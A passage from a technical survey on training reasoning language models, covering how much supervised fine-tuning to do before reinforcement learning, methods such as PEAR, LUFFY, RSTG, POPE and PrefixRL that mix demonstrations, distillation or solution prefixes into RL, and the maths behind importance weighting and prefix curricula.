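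But longer and more sophisticated demonstrations are not always better. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports several studies in which weak models struggled to learn from long reasoning traces. Suggested remedies include shorter solutions, smaller teacher models, and a medium-sized model that learns from a large model and then writes demonstrations for the small one.

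### How much SFT is enough

More SFT usually raises a model's score before reinforcement learning, but continuing until the score stops improving can make the later reinforcement learning less effective. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) show this in *When RL Fails after SFT*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the same maths demonstrations for either 2 or 32 passes, then ran identical reinforcement learning on both versions.

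| | 2 passes | 32 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy after SFT | 0.184 | 0.024 |
| MATH, one attempt, after SFT | 15.2% | 15.8% |
| MATH, best of several attempts, after SFT | 30.5% | 27.0% |
| Average over all tests, after SFT | 9.1% | 10.0% |
| Average over all tests, after reinforcement learning | 17.0% | 14.9% |

The longer training gave slightly better scores at first but clearly worse ones in the end. During reinforcement learning, the overtrained model had larger gradients, but its weights changed less and its reward improved less. Liu and colleagues call this a loss of *plasticity*, meaning that later training can no longer easily change the model.

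The damage is at least partly reversible. Averaging the overtrained model's weights equally with the original model's before reinforcement learning raised the average score after reinforcement learning from 14.9% to 17.0%. Resetting a small number of neurons to their original values as well raised it to 17.5%, although this repaired model had the lowest average score of all before reinforcement learning, at 5.4%.

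Few developers would train for thirty-two passes, and the results on other tasks were less clear. For an 8-billion-parameter model that handles customer requests, heavy SFT lowered the final score on retail tasks from 78.3% to 70.3% but raised it on airline tasks from 16.1% to 19.9%.

Kang and colleagues found the same pattern at more ordinary amounts of SFT. They trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, using more than a million GPU-hours. For a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model, the score after SFT kept improving for up to four passes over the data, but the score after reinforcement learning stopped improving after two. For Qwen3 models, more passes of SFT lowered the final score, even though the models looked much better than the base model before reinforcement learning. In runs with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the score after SFT explained only 43% of the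 variation in the final score.

In their comparisons, two passes over half of the examples usually did better than one pass over all of them with the same SFT budget. Training on only the shortest examples gave the fastest early progress but often a worse final result than training on a mixture of lengths. Short solutions are closer to what the model already writes, so it learns them easily but learns less from them.

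Stopping SFT too early is also harmful. Limozin and colleagues found that a bug in widely used training software discarded most of each batch's gradient during SFT in some memory-saving setups. A smaller bug weighted examples wrongly. Fixing both raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average after SFT from 48.3% to 54.0%, and reinforcement learning then started from a higher reward and ended with a higher score. A learning rate ten times lower, with larger batches and a different schedule, also gave a weaker model after SFT. A better score after SFT is therefore a good sign until the model starts to overfit, when it becomes misleading.

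Kang and colleagues propose two measurements for telling these cases apart before running reinforcement learning. One is the loss on demonstrations kept out of training, which starts to rise when the model overfits, even while its accuracy still improves. The other is pass@k at a large k. Both predicted the final result much better than accuracy after SFT did. The figures from Liu and colleagues fit this. The overtrained model ranked first when scored on a single attempt but second when scored on several, and it also ranked second after reinforcement learning.

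### Weighting demonstrations by what the model might write

SFT treats every token of every demonstration equally. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that some of this effort goes into text that the model will never revisit when it samples for itself. If a demonstration continues in a way that is very unlikely for the model, they reason, then the tokens leading up to that continuation are of little use. Their method, PEAR, reduces the loss on such tokens. In its simplest version, it multiplies the loss on a whole demonstration by

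w = π(y | x) / π_demo(y | x),

where π_demo is the model that wrote it. Other versions calculate a separate weight for each token or block of tokens from the part of the demonstration that follows.

Zhang and colleagues report the largest gains from PEAR on logic puzzles and AIME 2025. On the puzzles, with about 100,000 correct solutions from an 8-billion-parameter model, a 1.7-billion-parameter model reached a pass@1 of 38.3% after PEAR and reinforcement learning, compared with 13.1% after ordinary SFT and reinforcement learning. On AIME 2025, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's pass@8 rose from 5% to 35%, a difference of nine problems out of 30. Zhang and colleagues also compared many other ways of weighting the SFT loss and found, as Kang and colleagues had, that the ranking after SFT often changed after reinforcement learning. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the method that scored best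 after SFT scored worst after reinforcement learning.

PEAR has an awkward property where success is extremely rare. Averaged over demonstrations, the weighted gradient is

Σ π_demo(y | x) · w · ∇log π(y | x) = Σ π(y | x) ∇log π(y | x).

If the demonstrations cover all the correct responses and no others, this is exactly the policy gradient ∇p, with the small factor π(y | x) restored. If the student gives a demonstration a probability of 10⁻⁶ and its author gives it 10⁻², the demonstration would get only a ten-thousandth of its usual weight. In practice, PEAR keeps its weights within fixed limits, so the gradient doesn't vanish completely. But the weighting still favours demonstrations that the student was already relatively likely to produce, and a solution to a problem it has never solved is unlikely to be one of them.

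## Mixing offline and online samples in one update

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) before reinforcement learning uses every demonstration in advance, including those for problems the model would soon have solved by itself. A developer can instead add the demonstrations to the groups of rollouts during reinforcement learning. If all the model's attempts at a problem fail, the group still contains one success, so its advantages are not zero.

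### One demonstration among seven failures

Suppose the model makes seven attempts at the remainder problem, all wrong, and the training software adds a correct solution from a stronger model as the eighth sample in the group. The average reward rises from 0 to 1/8, and the advantages are the same as if one of the model's own eight rollouts had succeeded. The demonstration gets 7/8 and each failure gets −1/8 under Dr. GRPO, or about 2.65 and −0.38 under GRPO.

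The demonstration loses influence as the model improves, so the developer doesn't have to decide when the model should stop imitating it. If k of the seven rollouts succeed, the demonstration's advantage under Dr. GRPO is (7 − k)/8, which reaches zero when all seven do.

At the start, when p is close to zero, the seven failures contribute very little, because pushing down wrong responses moves the weights almost at random. Nearly all of the useful direction comes from the demonstration, whose contribution is the SFT gradient multiplied by 7/8.

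However, the policy gradient formula assumes that the policy itself sampled the responses, and here it did not.

### Why exact correction brings the problem back

The standard correction is the importance weight π(y | x) / μ(y | x), where μ is the distribution that the demonstrations come from. As in PEAR, μ cancels out, and the average update is

E_{y∼μ}[ (π(y | x) / μ(y | x)) · r(x, y) · ∇log π(y | x) ] = Σ π(y | x) r(x, y) ∇log π(y | x) = ∇p,

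as long as μ gives some probability to every correct response that the policy might write. This is the true policy gradient, and for an unsolved problem it is nearly zero.

In the earlier example, the model writes the single correct response y* once in a million attempts. If the demonstrator always writes y*, the weight is 10⁻⁶, the same factor by which the reward gradient was smaller than the SFT gradient. Using the weighted demonstration removes the noise, because every update follows the exact gradient without waiting a million rollouts for a success. But the gradient is as small as before, so learning is still far slower than with SFT.

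Having many correct responses does not change this. Suppose the demonstrations are the base model's own successes, which the developer collected by sampling until an attempt was right. Setlur and colleagues derive the exact weight for this case as

p · π(y | x) / π₀(y | x),

where π₀ is the base model and p its success rate. At the start of training π equals π₀, so the weight is simply p.

Any method that learns quickly from such demonstrations must therefore give them more weight than the correction allows, and it no longer follows the gradient of the expected reward. This bias can be harmless. If the demonstrations are a fresh sample of the policy's own successes and each gets a weight of 1, the average update is

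E[∇log π(y | x) | correct] = ∇p / p = ∇log p.

*Reinforce-Ada* estimates this gradient, which for a single problem points in the same direction as the true gradient. The bias matters more when the demonstrations come from another author, or when there is only one per problem. The update then favours the demonstrated solution over other correct solutions that might have been easier for the model to write.

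### What the weights do to unlikely tokens

The exact weight of a response is a product over all its tokens, so it is extremely unstable. If training makes each of 5,000 tokens 0.1% more likely than when the response was sampled, the product grows about 150-fold, and if each becomes 0.1% less likely, it shrinks by about the same factor. Practical methods therefore give each token its own weight, as GRPO does for slightly stale rollouts. This is much steadier but introduces a bias, because it ignores how likely the rest of the response is.

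The bias gives the least weight to the tokens the model most needs to learn. In the earlier example of a correct solution, the model gives 999 tokens a probability of 0.99 and one crucial token a probability of 0.001. If the demonstrator gave every token a probability of 1, the token weights are 0.99 and 0.001. The update then reinforces text the model would have written anyway and barely raises the probability of the crucial token.

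Clipping doesn't fix this, because when the advantage is positive it only limits weights that are too high and leaves a weight of 0.001 unchanged.

A developer could instead ignore where the demonstration came from and divide each token's probability by its value at the start of the batch. All weights then start at 1, and the first step treats the demonstration as SFT would. But the usual upper limit of 1.2 on the weight stops the crucial token's probability from rising much beyond 0.0012, from a start of 0.001.

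### LUFFY

Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) proposed the best-known method of this kind, LUFFY, in *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*. Each group contains seven rollouts and one demonstration, a solution by DeepSeek-R1. For the demonstration, LUFFY sets μ to 1 at every token, so the weight is the model's own probability π. This is mostly for convenience, because R1 and the model in training split text into tokens differently, and published collections of solutions don't record the probabilities. LUFFY also drops clipping for the demonstration.

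In this plain form, performance improved quickly, then stalled and ended at about the level of ordinary reinforcement learning. Entropy also fell much faster than usual. Yan and colleagues explain that training mainly reinforced demonstrated tokens that the model already gave high probability, which is the bias described above.

Their remedy, *policy shaping*, replaces the weight π with

f(π) = π / (π + γ), with γ = 0.1.

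The gradient for a token is then multiplied by the slope of this function, γ/(π + γ)². The table compares how strongly each method raises the raw score of a demonstrated token when the advantage is 1.

| Model's probability for the token | SFT | Weight π | LUFFY's shaped weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.082 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.225 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.069 |
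| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.001 |

Shaping moves the strongest push from tokens with a probability of 50% to those with a probability of about 8%. For very unlikely tokens, it enlarges the weighted gradient by at most a factor of 1/γ, or ten, so a token at 0.1% still gets only a hundredth of the push that SFT would give it. LUFFY is a compromise between exact weighting and imitation. It should work best on demonstrations whose tokens are unlikely under the model, but not extremely unlikely.

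Yan and colleagues also prove that importance-weighted training converges. If the weights stay between two fixed positive limits, the squared length of the gradient falls at least as fast as 1/√K over K steps. The bound gets weaker as the ratio between the largest and smallest weights grows. The result is of little use for unsolved problems, because their gradient is close to zero before training begins.

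The main experiments used Qwen2.5-Math-7B and about 45,000 problems with R1 solutions that a checker had accepted:

| Training | Six maths benchmarks | Three other benchmarks | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0% | 15.4% | |
| Reinforcement learning only | 45.5% | 57.3% | |
| SFT only | 44.1% | 47.5% | 192 |
| Reinforcement learning plus an SFT loss | 40.1% | 46.0% | 1,064 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 48.2% | 44.8% | 1,040 |
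| LUFFY | 50.1% | 57.8% | 616 |
| LUFFY, trained for longer | 50.4% | 61.8% | 1,040 |

(The three other benchmarks test science and general knowledge.)

LUFFY scores 4.6 points higher in mathematics than ordinary reinforcement learning, a substantial gain. On the other benchmarks, the two score about the same until LUFFY is trained for longer.

The comparison with SFT followed by reinforcement learning is less reliable, because it depends on how well the SFT stage worked. After fixing the bugs in that stage, Limozin and colleagues got the opposite ranking with the same model and about as many R1 solutions. Their average may cover somewhat different tests, but their model scored eight points higher after SFT alone, which suggests that LUFFY was compared with a weaker baseline than it should have been.

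Yan and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B on an easy set of problems, where R1's solutions were up to 2,000 tokens long, and a hard set, where they were up to 4,000. Ordinary reinforcement learning worked on the easy set, but on the hard set its reward collapsed to zero, while LUFFY's rose steadily.

They attribute the collapse to a lack of successful rollouts, which is probably only part of the explanation. By their description, the hard set includes the easy problems, which would be 7,300 of its 25,400. The model learned from those problems when it trained on them alone, so it should have earned some reward on them here too. Interference from the harder problems or some other instability may have contributed, but whatever the cause, the demonstrations prevented the collapse.

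### Adding an imitation loss

A simpler way to use both kinds of data is to add the two losses:

L = L_RL + λ · L_SFT.

In Yan and colleagues' comparison, this gave the worst result of all the trained models, below both reinforcement learning and SFT alone. It was also the slowest, which they attributed to the model copying R1's style of very long responses.

In the group method, a demonstration's advantage falls to near zero once the model solves the problem in its own way, so its influence fades automatically. With the sum, the SFT loss still pulls the model towards R1's wording. A smaller or decreasing λ might have done better. Setlur and colleagues say in their review of earlier work that methods of this kind often need reward shaping, entropy control and heavy tuning.

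Another option is to switch between the losses depending on how well the model does on a question. ReLIFT, a method from 2025, mostly runs reinforcement learning, but it also collects solutions to questions the model fails and periodically runs SFT on those solutions. On questions with mixed results, the model learns from the reward alone.

Han, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Distill Where You Fail*, switch within each update, and they use a teacher model for more than its solutions. Their method builds on *on-policy distillation*, in which the student writes a response and the teacher rates every token. The advantage of token t is

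Aₜ = log π_teacher(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

which is positive where the teacher considers the token more likely than the student does. These advantages are generally nonzero even when every rollout fails.

A first experiment tested which problems are worth using for distillation. A 1.7-billion-parameter student failed all eight attempts on about 9,000 of 57,000 maths problems, and the teacher succeeded in all eight of its attempts on about 2,000 of those. Distillation on the 9,000 problems gave better benchmark scores than on the full set, and using only the 2,000 gave the best scores. A teacher's ratings seem to help most on problems that the student cannot solve and the teacher reliably can.

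The full method, RSTG, runs ordinary GRPO on every group with a success. On an all-fail group it does three things:

- It multiplies the teacher's token advantages by the teacher's success rate on the problem.
- It applies them only to tokens where the student was uncertain or the two models disagreed strongly.
- It adds an SFT loss on a correct solution that the teacher wrote beforehand.

The SFT loss is included because the teacher's ratings of a failed attempt are mostly negative, so they discourage what the student wrote without showing it a correct solution. The teacher also has to rate each token as a continuation of text that may already contain a mistake.

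Han and colleagues tested three student models from the Qwen family, each with a stronger teacher from the same family. The table gives average accuracy on four maths benchmarks and two programming benchmarks:

| Method | 1.7 billion, maths | 1.7 billion, code | 4 billion, maths | 4 billion, code | 3 billion, maths | 3 billion, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 51.6% | 60.0% | 64.9% | 71.6% | 27.4% | 51.9% |
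| RL-ZVP | 49.5% | 59.9% | 62.5% | 75.6% | 27.2% | 57.5% |
| GRPO plus distillation on all problems | 51.4% | 64.6% | 63.4% | 79.0% | 27.8% | 61.6% |
| ReLIFT | 52.5% | 60.6% | 65.1% | 80.8% | 27.2% | 62.1% |
| RSTG | 55.4% | 67.1% | 66.9% | 82.1% | 28.7% | 63.5% |

Han and colleagues introduce RSTG to fix the poor results of simply adding distillation to GRPO. That simple combination brought no clear benefit in mathematics, but it beat GRPO by 4.5 to 9.6 points in programming. The case for using distillation selectively is therefore stronger in mathematics.

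RL-ZVP, which penalises failures according to the model's own uncertainty, did worse than GRPO on maths with all three students, although its developers had reported gains. It is the only method in the table besides GRPO that gets no information from a teacher. ReLIFT gets correct solutions from a teacher but hardly improved on GRPO in maths either, so this information alone doesn't guarantee a gain. All of these scores are from general benchmarks, which don't measure how many of the failed training problems the students later learned to solve.

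*Teaching the Way, Not the Answer* (2026) avoids the need for a stronger teacher by using the same model with a hint in its prompt. It distils only failed rollouts, on the grounds that successful ones already get an update from the reward, and that matching them to the teacher would only constrain solutions that are already correct.

Some related methods use a successful rollout from the same group as the guide. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that these methods have no guide when every rollout in the group fails. One of them, SSOPD, explicitly drops such groups.

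### Replaying the model's own successes

A model's own earlier successful attempt can also replace the demonstration. Li and colleagues suggested this after their *Knapsack RL* experiments because it would help with problems that a model solves once and then stops solving.

A success from a few updates ago is nearly on-policy, so its token weights are close to 1 and the choice of correction hardly matters. Reusing older successes is riskier. According to Setlur and colleagues, practical systems reuse data only from the last few iterations because large weights and noisy gradients can destabilise training.

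Their own experiment used much older data. During reinforcement learning on their 1,000 hard problems, whenever all current attempts at a problem failed, they added the base model's one stored solution to that problem to the update, with clipped token weights.

To measure the signal and the noise, they kept two running averages for every model weight, m for its gradient and v for the square of its gradient. From these they computed

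signal = √(Σ m²), noise = √(Σ (v − m²)),

with both sums taken over all weights of the model. The noise was much higher than in ordinary reinforcement learning. The signal was no stronger at first, then suddenly spiked, and the training reward collapsed.

Setlur and colleagues attribute the weak signal to tiny token weights, around 0.001. This fits the formula for the exact weight, since a problem that took 1,000 attempts to solve has an estimated p of 0.001. They say the collapse happens because the model is forced to update on very unlikely text, which it ends up memorising.

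The instability seems to come from repeatedly mixing old, weighted samples into the updates of a changing policy. An unfamiliar style cannot be the cause, because the base model wrote all the solutions. The model also trained without collapsing when SFT on the same solutions was followed by reinforcement learning, although its answers became less varied.

### Why the results differ

Qu and colleagues tried to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct with LUFFY on the problems it had failed 128 times, using human solutions as the demonstrations. They could not get the training to run stably, so they report no scores. This is weak evidence against the method, since a different configuration might have worked, but the instability is unsurprising given how the weights are calculated. When a human solution skips steps, a model that has not worked through them can assign almost no probability to the token that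 states the result. R1 spells out its reasoning, so its solutions probably contain fewer such jumps.

The two studies differed in their problems as well as in the source of their solutions. Yan and colleagues' 45,000 problems included many that the model could solve, so it kept receiving ordinary rewards. Qu and colleagues used only hard problems.

Solutions from a strong model don't guarantee success either. In *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained DeepScaleR-1.5B, a model that had already learned from R1's solutions and then gone through reinforcement learning. For each of 2,560 problems, they collected up to four correct solutions from QwQ, a 32-billion-parameter model. When most of a group's rollouts failed, they replaced some of them with QwQ's solutions. On the 2024 AIME problems, this did no better than simply continuing to train on the same data,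 and adding LUFFY's loss did not help.

Mu and colleagues suggest that the problems were beyond the model's capacity, or that reinforcement learning only strengthens reasoning that a model already has. Another possibility is that demonstrations had more to teach Qwen2.5-Math-7B than DeepScaleR. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 11.5% on the 2024 AIME problems, while DeepScaleR scored about 40%. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still had to learn long, explicit reasoning, and 45,000 examples could teach it that whether or not they contained the insight needed for any particular problem. Consistent with this, the length of LUFFY's responses moved towards that of R1's solutions early in training. DeepScaleR already reasoned this way, so it could learn only the solutions themselves from the demonstrations.

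If this is right, much of LUFFY's gain comes from teaching the model a way of working, and its benchmark scores are little evidence of whether LUFFY helps with problems that a well-trained model still cannot solve. Mu and colleagues' test does not settle this, because a benchmark of 30 problems cannot show whether the model learned to solve the training problems it had received solutions for.

### What the offline data must cover

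Researchers combined offline and online data in robotics and games long before they did so for language models. *Reward-agnostic Fine-tuning* (2023) cites six studies from 2017 to 2020 as evidence that the combination does better than either kind of data alone. Theorists have since worked out when to expect this advantage.

The central result comes from *Hybrid RL* (2022), which analyses an algorithm called Hy-Q. The algorithm learns a value function, which estimates the future reward of each possible action in each situation, and it repeats three steps:

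1. Act by choosing the action with the highest estimated value.
2. Add the resulting experience to a collection that also contains the offline data.
3. Fit the value function again to the whole collection.

The offline data must cover a good policy, meaning that the situations and actions that lead to a high reward appear in the data reasonably often. The theorem also requires the environment to have a certain simple structure. The data need not cover bad policies, because Hy-Q learns about those online. A value function fitted only to offline data can badly overestimate an action that the data never contain. Hy-Q then tries that action, receives a low reward, and corrects the estimate at the next fit. *Reward-agnostic Fine-tuning* extends the theory to offline data that cover only part of a good policy's behaviour, with online exploration covering the rest.

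For a language model, the situation is the problem plus the partial solution so far, and the action is the next token. A single correct solution includes every situation that a successful policy needs on that problem. One demonstration per problem therefore provides enough coverage in this sense, even if the model would write it only once in a million attempts. Whether it helps on other problems depends on how well the model generalises.

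Hy-Q chooses actions directly by their estimated value, so the small factor π(y*) does not appear here. It appears in a policy gradient, which scales each change by the probability that the policy already gives to the response. LUFFY and the other methods in this section have no value function, so the guarantee does not apply to them. Adding a value function would not be easy, because current critics track progress within a response poorly. But even without a critic, the model can use the partial solutions in a demonstration by starting its own rollouts from them.

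## Starting from partial solutions and hints

Supervised fine-tuning and mixed groups treat a demonstration as a target, so training makes its text more probable. A demonstration can also serve as a starting point. The training software gives the model only the opening part, called the *prefix*, and the model writes the rest. The checker scores the final answer as usual. The update then reinforces or suppresses only tokens the model wrote, which avoids the tiny importance weights and unfamiliar style that caused trouble when demonstrations were targets.

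### A chain of twenty steps

Suppose a problem takes 20 yes-or-no steps, only one sequence of answers earns the reward, and the model guesses at every step. Its success rate is 1/2²⁰, about one in a million, so a group of eight rollouts almost never contains a success. If the software supplies the first 17 correct steps, the model has to guess only three, so its success rate rises to 1/8. A group of eight then contains at least one success about 66% of the time (1 − (7/8)⁸).

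Once the model has learned the last three steps, the software supplies only 14. The model must now guess three new steps and repeat the three it knows, so its success rate is again about 1/8. Moving the starting point back to the beginning takes seven stages, with 17, 14, 11, 8, 5, 2 and finally 0 steps supplied. Some forgetting does little harm. If the model gets each learned step right only 95% of the time, its success rate at the start of the final stage is still about 10% (0.95¹⁸ × 0.5²), and more than half of the groups contain a success.

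The idea of starting near the end and working backwards comes from game playing. Salimans and Chen taught an agent to play Montezuma's Revenge by resetting the game to a late point in a recorded demonstration, then to earlier points as the agent improved. Resetting a language model is even simpler, because it can continue from just the problem and the text so far. R3, a method from 2024, moves the starting point backwards through a written solution in the same way.

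Setlur and colleagues use a chain of this kind to prove a worst-case gap between the two ways of training. If the correct sequence of H steps is random, and a method without the demonstration makes n attempts, the expected success rate of its final policy is at most

n/2^H + 1/(2^H − n).

For 20 steps and 1,000 attempts, this is about 0.1%. An algorithm that starts from points along the correct sequence can learn the whole chain without the number of attempts growing exponentially with H. However, the algorithm in the proof learns a value function and can start from any position in the demonstration. The guarantee does not cover the practical method that was tested, which has no value function and uses only a few starting points.

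### POPE and the shortest useful prefix

POPE, short for privileged on-policy exploration, is the method that Qu and colleagues developed for the problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed 128 times. It uses human-written solutions and works as follows:

1. The software cuts each solution at several evenly spaced points and finds the shortest prefix from which the base model succeeds at least once. If no prefix works, it picks a random one that covers less than a quarter of the solution.
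2. It puts the problem and the prefix in the prompt, with an instruction to study the partial solution, identify which steps it already contains, and continue from where it stops.
3. It runs GRPO on an equal mixture of these guided problems and the original, unguided ones.

A longer prefix would produce more successes but leave the model less to work out. In the chain of 20 steps, a model that starts from step 19 almost always gets a useful group but learns only one step from it.

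The table shows scores without and with guidance. In all cases the model sees only the plain problem during the test.

| Easy problems added to the training set | Hard set, pass@1 | Hard set, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.6% → 15.5% | 32.9% → 42.5% | 49.6% → 53.1% | 31.0% → 37.8% |
| 256 | 8.2% → 14.3% | 23.8% → 38.9% | 57.2% → 58.8% | 37.2% → 38.1% |
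| 1,000 | 2.2% → 14.0% | 25.1% → 36.4% | 61.9% → 62.0% | 37.0% → 40.5% |

When the model trained on hard problems alone, guidance added only two points to pass@1 on those problems but almost ten to pass@16, so it mainly increased the number of problems the model could solve occasionally. Guidance helped much more when the training mixture also included easy problems. Ray interference normally holds back progress on the hard problems in such mixtures, but with guidance the model kept most of its progress even with 1,000 easy problems in the mixture. This makes sense because the model succeeds on guided problems from the first steps of training, so the hard problems' contribution to the update no longer starts near zero.

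The hard set is also the training set, so the model had already seen the beginnings of these solutions. The benchmarks test general skill more cleanly, and the gains there are smaller. With 1,000 easy problems in the mixture, guidance added 3.4 points on HMMT and almost nothing on AIME.

### PrefixRL and the model's own rare successes

PrefixRL, the method of Setlur and colleagues, takes its prefixes from stored solutions that the model itself has written, one for each of the 1,000 problems that the 8-billion-parameter Llama model had failed 512 times. It cuts each solution at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length, then trains on the resulting 3,000 prefixed problems together with the 1,000 original ones. The update *masks* the prefix, or leaves its tokens out of the loss, so training never directly pushes the model to write them.

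Setlur and colleagues measured how the base model's accuracy on five of the problems depended on the length of the prefix. Accuracy stayed near zero until the prefix included a decisive idea, such as a particular lemma, and then jumped, perhaps because only routine work remained. In the chain of 20 steps, by contrast, every extra step doubles the success rate. Cutting each solution at three different points makes it more likely that at least one prefix gives the model a solution it can finish.

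Adding prefixed problems changes what training maximises, which could in principle lead it to a different policy. A *consistency theorem* rules this out for the best possible policy. Let m be the number of prefixed problems and J(π) the total expected reward on the original ones. No policy can earn more than 1 per prefixed problem, so the combined objective satisfies

J_pre(π) ≤ m + J(π).

Now assume that every stored solution is correct and that some policy the model can represent would reproduce all of them exactly. That policy earns m + J*, where J* is the highest possible reward on the original problems. A policy π̂ that maximises the combined objective must do at least as well, and therefore

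m + J(π̂) ≥ J_pre(π̂) ≥ m + J*,

which is only possible if J(π̂) = J*. The theorem says nothing about a run that ends before the optimum, as all real runs do. Such a run could earn nearly all its reward on the prefixed problems and still fail the original ones.

Setlur and colleagues compared methods by total compute, including the compute used to collect the correct solutions. PrefixRL reached the same training reward as the strongest alternative, SFT followed by reinforcement learning, with about half the compute. Its final accuracy on the original problems was more than 45 percentage points higher for Llama and about 30 points higher for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model.

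The gains also carried over to new problems. For Llama, pass@1 rose from 38.2% to 61.3% on AIME 2025 and from 29.2% to 49.4% on HMMT 2025. *Reuse your FLOPs* does not specify which model scored 38.2%, and it reports a 12% gain on AIME over SFT followed by reinforcement learning, so that training would have achieved part of the increase. Pass@64 improved even more than pass@1, which suggests that the model did not lose variety as it did after SFT.

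Much of the saving comes from shorter rollouts. A model that starts more than halfway through a solution has less left to write, and the average batch contained less than half as many sampled tokens as in ordinary reinforcement learning. The gradients were also larger and less noisy. Training had collapsed when the same solutions were included in the updates with importance weights, so the difference must have come from how they were used.

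The prefixes can come from a different model. Llama learned about as well from Qwen's prefixes as from its own, and Qwen's took fewer attempts to collect. Llama's prefixes helped Qwen less, perhaps because Llama is the weaker model and its solutions contained fewer useful ideas. A developer can therefore use PrefixRL on problems that the base model almost never solves, as long as another model can solve them.

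### How the skill reaches the unaided problem

It is not obvious why practice from the middle of a solution should help a model that has to start from the beginning. Let π(s | x) be the probability that the model writes the prefix s by itself, and V(s) its success rate from there. Successes that go through s contribute

π(s | x) · V(s)

to the unaided success rate. If training from s only teaches the model to finish, it can raise V(s) to 1 at most and leaves π(s | x) as it was. In the chain with 17 steps supplied, V(s) rises from 1/8 to 1, so the unaided success rate rises eightfold, from one in a million to about one in 130,000. That is still hopeless.

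Moving the starting point backwards solves this in the chain, but neither POPE nor PrefixRL moves it. POPE uses one fixed prefix per problem, and PrefixRL uses three, each covering at least 40% of the solution. Both also train on the original problems, so they can reinforce an unaided success once one occurs, but something still has to make that first success more likely.

Setlur and colleagues showed that a model can improve on the original problems without training on them. They trained only on prefixed problems and tested the model with prefixes of every length, including none. Accuracy rose first near the lengths used in training, then at shorter lengths, and eventually with no prefix at all. They call this *back-generalization*. When all the training prefixes were very long, it took many more steps, but accuracy without a prefix had still improved after 800. When the prefixes came from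 a different model and were mostly long, training helped little even after 800 steps.

Qu and colleagues explain the transfer by *stitching*. Guided training teaches the model to succeed from certain promising states, so the unaided model only has to reach one of those states or something close to it. A state here is the model's internal representation of the text so far, which can be similar for texts with different wording. The researchers argue that long reasoning makes stitching much easier, because a reasoning model often restates the problem, checks earlier steps and starts again. During guided rollouts it therefore visits states closer to the beginning and learns to succeed from those as well.

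They tested this by changing the instruction so that the model had to use the partial solution silently, without repeating, paraphrasing or mentioning any of it. If restating and revisiting the earlier steps matters, this should weaken the transfer to unguided problems. The model solved more of the guided problems than with the normal instruction, but its pass@32 on the unguided versions was lower. On one problem they examined closely, the model trained with the normal instruction reused ideas from the partial solution when it worked unaided, while the other model hardly did.

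The result fits the stitching account, but it also has a simpler explanation. When the model restates the partial solution's main ideas in a successful response, training reinforces the restatement along with the rest of the response. Under the altered instruction, those ideas appear only in the prompt, and training doesn't reinforce prompt text. The experiment doesn't distinguish this explanation from an overlap between internal states.

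Setlur and colleagues argue that stitching in the narrow sense, where the model only learns to finish from states it might reach by chance, cannot explain their results. They trained on single hard problems with partial solutions as prefixes, and counted how often certain keywords appeared in the responses. On one problem, about 90% of responses to the prefixed versions at first used the Erdős–Gallai theorem, because more than half of the prefixes mentioned it. During training, this share fell steadily, while an approach based on a theorem of Dirichlet, initially in under 2% of responses, became common. The same changes appeared in the opening part of the model's responses to the original problem, on which it had never trained. The model had therefore changed how it began and moved away from the method in the prefixes.

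A second experiment put an entire solved problem in the prompt before the one to be solved. Two of the problems were closely related, as both were about whether a network can exist in which everyone has the same number of connections. When the model trained on solving one of them with the other and its solution in the prompt, its pass@4 reached 63% on the first and 60% on the second, although it had only practised solving the first. Ordinary training on the first problem alone brought pass@4 on that problem to 18%, with limited transfer to the second. Putting an unrelated problem in the prompt did not give this benefit. Training made the text of the solution in the prompt only slightly more probable, so the model had not memorised it.

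These experiments cover only a handful of problems, and the two explanations overlap. Qu and colleagues also rely on shared internal representations, and Setlur and colleagues also suspect that backtracking leads the model into states near the beginning. (Setlur is a lead author of both papers.) The explanations differ on how much of the gain comes from better beginnings and how much from better endings. One could measure this by having the base model write the first part of each unaided response and the trained model finish it. Any gain that remains would come from better endings.

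### Hints instead of prefixes

A solution prefix commits the model to one route, but a hint can provide the missing idea and leave the route open. In the remainder problem, for example, a prefix might contain the first few calculations, while a hint might only suggest looking at powers of 7 that leave a remainder of 1.

Scaf-GRPO, a method from 2025, provides hints in tiers, from general to specific, so that the model gets no more help than it needs. A powerful outside model writes the hints. NuRL, from the same year, needs only the known answer. The model being trained explains how to arrive at the answer and condenses the explanation into a short, abstract hint. NuRL adds the hint only if every attempt at the problem without a hint has failed. This resembles the rationalization step in STaR, but the explanation only helps the model find a solution and is not a training target, so a flawed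 explanation does less damage.

In SAGE (2026), the model writes hints using both the reference solution and its own attempts, so the hints can address the mistakes it actually makes. HILL (2026) uses a second copy of the model to write the hints. Neither method needs an outside teacher, but both take about twice as long to train as ordinary GRPO.

QuestA (2025) is the crudest of these methods because it uses the first half of the reference solution as the hint for every question, regardless of difficulty. For some problems this hint reveals nearly the whole solution, while for others it ends before the decisive idea.

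### Adjusting the amount of help

As a model improves, a prefix that once gave a success rate of 30% may give 95%, and most groups then contain only successes. AdaBack (2025) adjusts the length of the prefix for each problem according to the model's recent rewards. This requires returning to the same problem often, but in a large training set a problem may come up only two or three times, with eight rollouts each time, which is too few to track its difficulty.

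Beliaev (2026), in *Max Out GRPO Signal*, gets round this by controlling one base length for the whole training set. The target is a success rate of 50%, where the factor p(1 − p) in the policy gradient is largest. Every ten steps, the software measures the success rate s over thousands of recent rollouts and adjusts the base length ρ, the share of the solution that the model receives, by the secant method:

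ρ_new = ρ + (0.5 − s) · (ρ − ρ_old) / (s − s_old).

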